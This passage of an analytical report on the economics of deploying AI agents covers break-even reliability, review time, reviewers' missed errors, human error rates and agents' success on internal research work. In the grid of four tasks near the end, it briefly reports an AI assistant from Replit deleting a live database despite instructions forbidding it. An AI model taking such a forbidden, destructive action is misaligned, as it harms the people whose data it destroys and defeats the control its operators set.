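If failures are independent, allowing three attempts reduces this to about $59. The employer pays for 1.75 attempts on average, or $43.75, and a person does the one task in eight that fails all three, which adds $15. But under the one-third split from the previous section, where retries help with only a third of tasks, three attempts cost about $93, because the employer pays for 1.92 attempts on average and a person does 37.5 percent of the tasks.

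| Attempts allowed | Independent failures, $25 per attempt | One-third split, $25 per attempt | One-third split, $5 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85.00 | $85.00 | $65.00 |
| 2 | $67.50 | $87.50 | $57.50 |
| 3 | $58.75 | $92.92 | $54.58 |

With perfect review, another attempt is profitable if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by H, which is 21 percent here. After one failure under the one-third split, the chance is only 17 percent, so even the second attempt loses money. The last column assumes that a program checks the result perfectly at no cost. The chance then has to exceed only 4 percent, and all three attempts are profitable. Cheap tests can therefore make retries profitable even when many failures repeat.

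A retry needs a much higher chance of success when review is imperfect, because the reviewer may catch the first failure but miss the second. After a caught failure, the employer can pay a person $120 for correct work or try the agent again. The retry is cheaper only if its chance of success is above the p* calculated without human error. With a $20 review that catches 90 percent of failures and a $5,000 loss from each missed one, the agent must succeed on 84 percent of the tasks it has just failed. In the office-work tests described earlier, the best agent's second run passed a little more than a third of the tasks that its first run had failed. That rate would justify a retry if review were perfect, but it is far below the 84 percent needed here.

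Retries can also change which steps of a job are worth handing to an AI system. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can let an AI system do several steps in a row and check only the last. If each attempt takes a worker t minutes, including the check, and succeeds with probability q, the expected time until success is t/q. For a chain of steps, q is the product of the steps' success rates, but t includes checking only the final step.

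In one example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. The AI system succeeds on them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time, and checking the last step takes 4 units. When each step is considered separately, the first two take less human time by hand, and the lowest total is 35.4 units. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The middle step is worth automating despite its 30 percent success rate, because leaving it to a person would interrupt the chain and require more human work.

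This result depends on retries being independent and continuing until one succeeds, which takes about four attempts on average. If the firm allowed only one attempt at the chain and then had a person do all three steps, the cost would be 33.0 and the saving would almost disappear. One check can still cover several steps, but the size of the saving depends on whether failures repeat.

### Models in which cost rises exponentially

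In February 2026, Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combined Ord's constant hazard rate with the price of running an agent. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. An agent's cost per attempt does too, but the number of attempts needed for one success doubles each time the task gets longer by the agent's 50% horizon. The cost per success is therefore

cost of one attempt × 2^(t/h)

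where t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon. Stakenborg concluded that there is a sharp limit to the length of task worth automating and that cheaper AI can't move it much.

An accompanying online calculator, *The Half-Life Tax*, has default values of 22 cents per agent step, 80 steps per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of five hours and a human wage of $150 an hour. At these values, an attempt costs $17.60 for each hour the task would take a person. The table compares retrying until the agent succeeds, as in Stakenborg's model, with making one attempt and giving the task to a person if it fails. Both calculations assume that checking whether the agent succeeded costs nothing.

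| Human time | Chance of success | Person only | Agent, retried until it succeeds | One agent attempt, then a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 33% | $1,200 | $427 | $945 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $2,400 | $2,588 | $2,420 |
| 24 hours | 3.6% | $3,600 | $11,767 | $3,893 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $6,000 | $180,224 | $6,681 |

The 40-hour task looks so expensive only because the employer keeps paying for attempts that almost always fail. If the employer can give the task to a person after one failed attempt, they lose at most the price of that attempt. An employer who knows that the chance of success is only 0.4 percent wouldn't make even one. The cost of retrying does grow exponentially, but the employer can avoid it by using a person instead. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an earlier framework for comparing models by the expected cost of a correct answer, also includes a human expert among the options,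 so that the lowest expected cost stays finite even when no model can do the task.

The fallback doesn't change the task length at which the agent stops saving money. In both columns, the agent is worth using only while its chance of success exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the cost of a person, or 17.60/150 = 12 percent. With a constant hazard, the chance of success falls to that level on tasks of about 15.5 hours. The cost of review and missed errors has a much larger effect on this maximum length.

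| Assumption | Break-even reliability | Longest task that pays, constant hazard | Longest task that pays, falling hazard (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review, free | 12% | 15.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Perfect review, takes 20% of human time | 32% | 8.3 hours | 10.3 hours |
| The same review misses 10% of failures, each costing ten times the person's work | 64% | 3.2 hours | 2.7 hours |

Paying for review cuts the longest worthwhile task roughly in half, and missed errors bring it below the agent's 50% horizon. The choice between the two hazard curves matters most in the first row, where the employer accepts very low success rates, and changes the result by only half an hour in the last row.

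Stakenborg is right that longer horizons help more than lower prices. Under a constant hazard, making the agent in the middle row free would raise the length of the longest worthwhile task from 8.3 to 11.6 hours, whereas doubling its 50% horizon would raise it to 16.6 hours. Better review can help as much as a longer horizon. Catching the remaining 10 percent of failures, which is the difference between the last row and the middle one, more than doubles that length with no change to the agent.

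### The cost model in GDPval

OpenAI published a simpler version of the comparison in October 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on realistic office work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, reports and presentations. For the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, an expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes and cost $86.

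In their model, an expert reviews the output and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. With one attempt, the average cost is a + r + (1 − w)H, where w is the share of outputs that graders preferred to a human expert's work. This is the formula above with perfect review and no human error, so break-even reliability is (a + r)/H. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, which makes its break-even reliability about 24 percent. The table shows the cost of an unaided expert divided by the cost of using each model. Values below 1 mean that using the model cost more.

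| Model | Win rate | One attempt, then an expert | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 looks 474 times cheaper than an expert if the cost of reviewing and redoing its work is left out. The figures for repeated attempts assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which the earlier example showed is risky. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this assumption can also err in the other direction, because an expert who sees a bad result can improve the instructions before trying again.

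The win rate is also a strict definition of success. Other experts who reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's most often rated them acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. An employer who redid only those would redo about 18 percent of all tasks and pay about $151 per task, making GPT-5 2.4 times cheaper than an expert instead of 1.18 times.

About 3 percent of the losing outputs were catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. These failures occurred on nearly 2 percent of all tasks. Without review, they alone would cancel the saving if each cost more than about $20,000. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such losses and errors in the human experts' work.

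The cost of review also limits models newer than GPT-5. With this much checking, even a model that never failed would cost about $87 per task, about a quarter of the expert's cost. Lijo makes the same point about speed. If someone spends 109 minutes reviewing every output, GPT-5's workflow can be at most 3.6 times faster than an expert, compared with the roughly hundredfold speed-up in OpenAI's announcement.

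In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this limit to become the main constraint on automation. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task will keep falling with the price of computing, while the cost of checking the work depends on human time and expertise. GDPval's figures already fit this description, since review made up about 99 percent of the cost of a successful GPT-5 task. The argument is weaker where programs can do the checking, as in much of software, and strongest for long, unusual jobs whose faults take an expert hours to find.

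### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits the cost of setting up an agent, such as connecting it to the employer's systems and writing its instructions. If setup costs $10,000 and the agent does 1,000 tasks, this adds $10 to each task and raises p* with perfect review from 21 to 29 percent. Over only 100 tasks, it adds $100 to each, and the agent would cost more than it saves even if it always succeeded.

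Employers also have to find out how reliable the agent is. To be 95 percent confident that its success rate exceeds 84 percent, an employer needs to see 18 successes in a row on representative tasks. A threshold of 97.7 percent requires 129 successes in a row, and the 99.5 percent that would justify dropping the $20 review requires about 650. In another example, Lijo calculates that an employer needs 352 clean results before it can safely stop checking.

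Sometimes the evidence never justifies handing the work over to an AI system. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method that lets a system answer without an expert only if there is enough evidence that its error rate meets a set limit. The method was tested on 1,676 difficult questions, most of which required several calculations. With a limit of 5 percent, it approved no version of the system in any of 30 repetitions, even after 800 expert evaluations. This was partly because the system made too many errors, but the same rule can also reject a system that makes few errors if the trial is too small.

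The formula also leaves out the cost of delay. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a charge for the time drafts spend waiting for a reviewer. An extra minute on one draft holds up every draft behind it, so the effect grows quickly when the reviewer is busy. In the simplest queueing model, if a reviewer gets two drafts an hour and takes an average of 20 minutes on each, drafts wait an average of 40 minutes. At 25 minutes per draft, the average wait is over two hours. A longer review can therefore catch more errors and still be a bad choice for urgent work. The formula also omits the value of getting work sooner when an agent is much faster than a person.

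The formula uses a single amount for L, regardless of who is liable for it. If a missed error costs $5,000 in total but the employer bears only $500, the employer's break-even reliability without review is 77 percent instead of 97.7 percent. An unreviewed agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would then cost the employer $105 per task, less than the $120 for a person, but the total cost including other people's losses would be $1,005. Catalini and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as agents get cheaper, and recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm. The formula also uses the same L for people and agents, although a contract or an insurer may treat their mistakes differently.

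The formula uses only averages, so it leaves out the risk that many copies of one model fail together. Suppose a firm gives an unreviewed agent 1,000 two-hour tasks a day, and it fails on 2 percent of them. If the failures are independent, the firm saves $115,000 in labour on a typical day and loses about $100,000 to failures, a net gain of about $15,000. If a shared flaw instead makes every copy fail on one day in fifty, the averages are the same, but the firm loses $5 million on that day. A firm that couldn't survive such a loss needs a higher success rate than p*, or a different system for some of the work.

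## Estimating review time, missed errors and human error rates

An employer usually knows what a person's work costs and can see the agent's price on a bill. Break-even reliability also depends on three things that are harder to find out: how long review takes, how many of the agent's failures it misses, and how often people get the same work wrong. Published studies, mostly from software and medicine, give starting values, but these vary so much between tasks that an employer should also measure its own.

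### Review time

The most detailed measurements come from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025. In the trial, 16 developers did 246 real tasks averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

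The researchers also labelled developers' activity in screen recordings, in segments of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4 percent waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without AI, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and idling. For a task that takes two hours without AI, review and cleanup would take about 13 minutes, which is 9 percent of the longer working time with AI.

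In OpenAI's GDPval study, by comparison, review took 27 percent of the time an expert needed for the task. The GDPval experts had to judge a finished product, whereas METR's developers could reject code as soon as it looked wrong, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that programmers spent 22.4 percent of their time verifying suggestions from code-completion tools. For a first estimate, an employer could assume that review takes 10 to 30 percent of the time a person would need to do the task.

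The 19 percent slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The estimate was uncertain even for the tools of early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates a 66 to 79 percent chance that AI slowed developers down on average, assuming such effects vary as much between studies as they do in medicine and economics.

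In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18 percent among the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent among the new recruits (interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also worked on other things while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

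METR avoided both problems in a pilot published in November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. All participants had AI and worked on the same problem, speeding up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and counted only active human time, up to eight hours. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so an employer can't use it to estimate how much time either model saves over working without AI. It does suggest that estimates of supervision time go out of date with each new generation of models.

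Review may be the part of the work that shrinks least. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. In the second survey, 82 percent said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six activities on which developers did not, on average, report spending less time. Other people also do some of the checking. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 412 employees of the software company JetBrains. It found that 55 percent had to deal with material they suspected colleagues had made with AI, and that this took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. An employer who times only the person using the agent will leave out these hours.

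Self-reports are a poor substitute for measured time. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, and the median answer was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. Kwa (2026) estimates a more than twofold gain for researchers at Anthropic, based on the company's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree, and the amount of code merged is not a measure of how long anyone spent checking it.

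A log of 20 or 30 tasks is enough for a usable estimate. It should record prompting, waiting, checking and correcting time separately, because each enters the cost comparison differently. Prompting is part of the cost of an attempt. Waiting costs nothing if the person does other work meanwhile. Checking is the cost of review, which the employer pays on every task, including those the agent got right. Correcting happens only after a failure, so its cost replaces that of redoing the task. METR's 9 percent combines checking and correcting, so it somewhat overstates checking time.

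### Missed errors

The share of failures that reviewers catch varies more than review time does. It depends mostly on whether the reviewer has something independent to compare the output with.

Errors in medical transcription are relatively easy to catch, because a wrong word often makes no sense in its sentence and the transcriptionist can check it against the doctor's recording. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated to speech recognition software. The software made 7.4 errors per hundred words. After professional transcriptionists had edited the notes, 0.4 per hundred remained, so review removed about 95 percent of the errors.

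Radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when they were given wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard risk categories, each shown with a suggested category supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 45 percent. In the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, wrong answers likewise made many consultants worse at a problem they could otherwise have solved.

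Spreadsheets are an intermediate case, because a reviewer can check every formula but has to think about each one. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to find them. Students caught 63 percent of the errors working alone and 83 percent in groups of three, which took three times the labour.

For agents that write code, the best evidence on human reviewers is indirect. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half (51 percent) found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69 percent said that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Careful code review also does not cover everything an agent does, since a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. Yet 61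 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Automatic tests also leave gaps. METR's *Notes* include a finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests, though a maintainer may reject code that works.

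People also leave some output unreviewed. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers working with an agent read its changes or explanations after 75 percent of its responses. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. That figure is a lower limit on how much they checked, since someone can read an answer carefully and have nothing to ask. The rate was higher for requests that needed more expertise. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of the failures in the output they read, but reads only 75 percent of the output, they catch about 68 percent of all failures.

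#### When errors become rare

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

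The table assumes people reviewing an agent's work respond in the same way. The last column uses the two-hour task from the previous section, with a review cost of $20, a $5,000 loss from each missed error and no human errors.

| Agent's failure rate | Failures that review misses | Missed errors per 1,000 tasks | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 | 79% |
| 10% | 16% | 16 | 89% |
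| 1% | 30% | 3 | 94% |

A better agent still means fewer missed errors overall, but they fall by a factor of 12 while the agent's failures fall by a factor of 50. Reviewers catch a smaller share of failures as the agent improves, so the required reliability rises. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would be comfortably good enough if its reviewers stayed as alert as they were when half its work was wrong, but with the detection rate in the second row it barely breaks even. The exact percentages may not apply to reading a contract, which is not much like searching a picture. Still, an employer who measured detection during a trial, when failures were common, should expect a lower rate in regular use.

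#### Measuring detection directly

The simplest way to estimate how many errors reviewers miss is Panko's method of planting known errors in ordinary output, letting reviewers work as usual, and counting how many they find before anything goes out. The planted errors should copy the agent's real mistakes, since invented ones tend to be easier to see, and should be about as rare as real failures.

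Estimates from small samples can be badly wrong. If reviewers find 27 of 30 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 percent. For the two-hour task, break-even reliability is 93 percent if the true detection rate is at the low end of that interval and 57 percent if it is at the high end. If reviewers find 270 of 300 errors, the range for break-even reliability narrows to between 79 and 88 percent.

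The detection rate can also be estimated without planted errors by having two reviewers check the same output separately. If the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, 12 of which the first also found, the first reviewer's detection rate is about 80 percent (12 of 15), which suggests about 25 errors in all. This works only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If some errors look right to everybody, which is a serious worry with fluent text, the estimated detection rate will be too high.

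### Human error rates

Employers often compare an agent with a perfect worker, perhaps because they see the agent's mistakes during a trial and rarely audit their staff. The cost comparison gives a different standard. When nobody reviews the work and an agent's error costs the same as a person's, the formula from the previous section reduces to

p* = (1 − e) − (H − a)/L

The first term is the employee's success rate. The second is the saving on each task as a share of the loss, so a cheaper agent may be slightly less reliable than the employee and still be worth using. For the two-hour task with a 2 percent human error rate, the saving is 2.3 percent of the loss, so the agent needed a success rate of 95.7 percent rather than the employee's 98 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also judged six models against an employee standard, using tasks from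 Epoch AI's own work.

People doing routine work often have a low error rate per item but a high one per task. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2025) pooled published results on clinical data. When one person entered the data once, 0.29 percent of fields were wrong. When two people entered the same data and resolved the differences, the error rate was 0.14 percent. Copying information from medical records, which requires finding and interpreting it first, had an error rate of 6.57 percent.

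If errors are independent, an error rate of 0.29 percent per field means that 25 percent of 100-field forms contain at least one mistake. An agent that completed 80 percent of such forms without error would look unreliable on a benchmark but would outperform the clerk, who completes 75 percent without error. Comparing the agent with a person therefore requires scoring both on the same unit of work.

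*What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reports human error rates of about half a percent for simple mechanical actions, such as typing, and about 5 percent for more complex ones, such as writing a line of a program. At 5 percent per line, almost every 100-line program would contain an error. Programmers test their code and fix most of these errors before anyone else sees it, so the formula should use the error rate that remains after a person's ordinary checks.

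Estimates of human error rates should also separate serious errors from minor ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 42 percent of the medical notes still contained at least one error after a doctor had signed them, but only about 6 percent of those errors were clinically significant. An employer who assigned every human slip the cost of a medical accident would set the agent's required reliability far too low. Counting every slip by the agent but only the serious ones by staff would set it too high.

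A fair way to measure human error rates is to mix finished work from people and agents, remove the names, and have the same experts grade all of it. If errors are rare, this takes hundreds of tasks, just as it does for agents.

### A horizon relative to human success

The same reasoning supports a proposal from early 2026 to define an agent's time horizon as the longest task on which it succeeds as often as people do, instead of fixing the success rate at 50 or 80 percent. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so the required rate falls with length. The horizon is the task length at which a success curve fitted to the agent's results crosses one fitted to people's.

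In the notation of the earlier sections, the agent has a 50% horizon h and slope β, and people have a 50% horizon g and slope γ (gamma). The two success rates are equal when (t/h)^β = (t/g)^γ. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

ln t = (β ln h − γ ln g) / (β − γ)

In METR's original data, the people hired to time the tasks had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a steeper slope, about 0.83. The curves cross at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 was more reliable than these people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

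For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The result is this large because the formula divides by a number close to zero when the model's slope, here about 0.58, is nearly the same as the human one. With the same 50% horizon, a slope of 0.60 would give about 500 years, a slope of 0.70 would give about 310 hours, and a slope of 0.80 would give 57 hours. METR's estimates of this model's slope differ between task suites by about as much as these values do.

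The human curve matters just as much. It predicts that the people METR tested would succeed on 22 percent of 16-hour tasks. METR has said that it did not give them strong enough incentives, so a skilled, well-paid person might do much better. If such people succeeded on half of 16-hour tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes. The next table shows the success rates that the three curves predict.

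| Human time | METR's people | Claude Opus 4.5 | People if half succeed at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| 2 hours | 47% | 63% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 43% | 56% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 33% | 50% |

The success rates are much easier to interpret than the crossing point. Opus 4.5 is about ten percentage points or more ahead of METR's human group at every task length in the table. Against the stronger human group, it is slightly ahead on short tasks and 17 points behind on the longest. Changing the human success rate by a factor of two moves the horizon by a factor of more than ten billion. This happens because the horizon is the point where the human and AI curves cross, and nearly parallel curves can cross almost anywhere.

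Even the stronger baseline may underestimate people. It changes only how quickly their success declines with task length, so it still sets their failure rate on one-minute tasks at 7 percent, about twice that of Opus 4.5. Few employers would keep a skilled worker who failed that often. If people failed fewer than about 3 percent of one-minute tasks, as seems likely, their curve under this baseline would stay above the model's at every length from one minute up, and the two would not cross in that range.

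Better human baselines would need people who already know the kind of work, pay that depends on success, and enough time to finish. Several people should attempt each task, and researchers should record whether those who failed gave up, ran out of time or submitted incorrect work. METR collected its data mainly to measure how long tasks take, so it could leave out failed attempts. For estimating human error rates, failures are the main result, and very short tasks matter as much as long ones because they determine one end of the curve relating success rate to task length.

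Such data are getting harder to collect. *cyborg evals*, a post on LessWrong, argues that almost all software engineers now depend on language models, so someone working without one would be slower than an engineer of a few years ago. This matters less to an employer, whose realistic alternative to an agent is often a person who uses AI. In that case, the relevant comparison is with that person's success rate, cost and speed.

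### Four tasks sorted by loss and ease of checking

Before measuring anything, an employer can narrow down how reliable an agent must be by asking how much a missed error would cost and how easily a reviewer could find it. The grid sorts four ordinary tasks by these two properties and gives a plausible range of break-even reliability for each.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | A data entry clerk types paper survey forms into a database: 20–25% | A market research analyst writes an internal briefing on competitors: 25–65% |
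| **Large loss** | An accounts clerk prepares payments to suppliers: 40–90% | A hospital doctor writes a discharge summary from a patient's records: 95–98% |

These ranges come from the version of the previous section's cost comparison in which redone work contains errors as often as other human work. Each agent attempt costs 5 percent of what the person costs. The other inputs are judgments, informed where possible by the studies above. Review costs are shares of the person's cost, and losses are multiples of it. The first figure in each pair gives the low end of the range.

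| Task | Cost of review | Failures caught | Loss from a missed error | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey forms | 20% | 95% or 80% | 1× or 3× | 25% |
| Competitor briefing | 25% | 70% or 50% | 1× or 5× | 10% |
| Supplier payments | 10% | 99% or 95% | 50× or 200× | 0.1% |
| Discharge summary | 40% | 60% or 30% | 50× or 200× | 1% |

People make at least one mistake in 25 percent of the 100-field survey forms. A wrong answer in one form barely affects a survey, and a reviewer can check it against the paper original. The agent therefore needs to save only enough labour to pay for the checking.

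The analyst's briefing takes longer to verify, since a reviewer may have to trace each claim to its source and can't easily tell if a competitor is missing. If the briefing only helps a manager prepare for a meeting, errors do little harm, and an agent that fails a third of the time can still be useful. If the company will use it to set prices, the task belongs in the bottom row.

Supplier payments have the widest range because the result depends heavily on the share of failures the check catches. Software can compare the amount and bank details of each payment with an approved invoice before any money moves. The 0.1 percent human error rate assumes that the same software checks the clerk's work. With the larger loss, raising the share of failures caught from 95 to 99 percent lowers break-even reliability from 91 to 67 percent. Improving the check this much is probably easier than improving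 the agent.

A discharge summary tells the next doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient should take. Its most dangerous errors may be omissions, and to find those a reviewer has to reread the records, which is much of the original work. A doctor who treated the patient would catch more errors than a colleague who did not. Even at the low end of the range, the agent must fail on no more than one summary in twenty. Breaking up the task may help. For example, software could compare the medicine list with the prescribing system, leaving the narrative to the doctor.

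A task counts as easy to check here only if someone can find the error before it does harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Work of this kind belongs on the right of the grid unless the agent has to wait for approval or the employer can restore what it changes. Rabanser and colleagues also note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Comparing labour costs would not produce such a target, so where a failure could kill people, an employer should start from the safety standard for the work rather than the break-even formula.

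## Comparing benchmark horizons with success on real paid work

A benchmark horizon is useful to an employer only if the agent does about as well on the employer's own work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how far agents get with work their own staff would otherwise do. OpenAI's success rates are well below what METR's time horizons suggest. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the agents and how much from how OpenAI and METR each count a success.

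### OpenAI's record of delegated research

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents tasks throughout the day, and the company estimates how often the agents finish without anyone stepping in. The latest estimates are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two ranges of task length.

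| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A September report in the same series, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how OpenAI first made such estimates. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at each task, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. OpenAI doesn't time people doing the work, whereas METR does for most of its tasks. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier can't establish. If these made up a third of all tasks, a reported success rate of 46 percent could mean a true rate anywhere from 31 to 64 percent. OpenAI updated its method before November, so figures from the two reports shouldn't be combined.

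The September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. The hours are estimated human time, although Fortune (2026) described them as the time agents took. In the September report, OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35 percent success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI gave no success rate for it.

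Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing the other 75 percent of the inference tasks, but they may have finished some of those with a person's help.

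These differences make the trend hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents did only these two kinds of work and never improved at either. If monitoring grew from 10 percent of their tasks to 39 percent, their overall success rate would still rise from 30 to 46 percent. A smaller shift like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses of agents that grew most between January and August.

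Researchers may also give agents harder work as their trust in them grows, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task in October may be less clearly specified than one in March. The changing mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole increase, given how much agents improved on fixed benchmarks over the same months, but it makes the doubling from 23 to 46 percent only a rough measure of their progress.

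#### Why agents can be useful at these rates

A 46 percent success rate would be far too low for unreviewed work with expensive errors. It is more than enough for the two-hour task in the break-even example, where the agent needed only 21 percent if review was perfect. Much research code is close to the perfect-review case, because a researcher can run it and look at the result before relying on it.

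The two kinds of work at the extremes also need different success rates. Inference code can be tested before anyone uses it, so even a low success rate may save labour. A monitoring agent that misses a fault can waste days of expensive computing, and people may not notice until later. The agents' 79 percent success rate on monitoring could therefore be less adequate than their 25 percent on code.

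Counting only unaided successes also understates what agents are worth. Suppose a three-hour task costs $180 when a person does it, and an agent's attempt plus a perfect review costs $40. The agent finishes 46 percent of such tasks alone and another 25 percent with help that costs $15 per task, and a person redoes the rest. The average cost is $96 per task. It would be $137 if a person also redid the tasks that needed help.

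OpenAI's researchers appear to find agents valuable. Their median use in October would have cost $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But the people OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment. OpenAI also sells agents, so its staff are not typical customers.

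### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some components of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. The news site Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

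Google's 88 percent covers code changes generally, including any that nobody tried to hand over in full, so it is not a failure rate. OpenAI's percentages cover only tasks that someone gave to an agent. If Google's staff delegated a quarter of their changes completely, and agents finished 46 percent of those unaided, 88.5 percent of all changes would still involve a person. The 88 percent is therefore consistent with Google's agents being as reliable as OpenAI's or considerably less reliable.

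A third measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures how much work Anthropic hands over to Claude, and an employer can't convert it into a success rate.

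### Naam's comparison at 80 percent success

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. At 80 percent success, Naam puts the horizons extrapolated from METR's data at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

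METR had not measured all the models in the comparison, so Naam estimated horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. The estimates use the relationship between ECI scores and METR horizons in models that have both. Naam matched the models on each side, so the ratios of 33 and 41 do not come from comparing an old internal model with a new public one.

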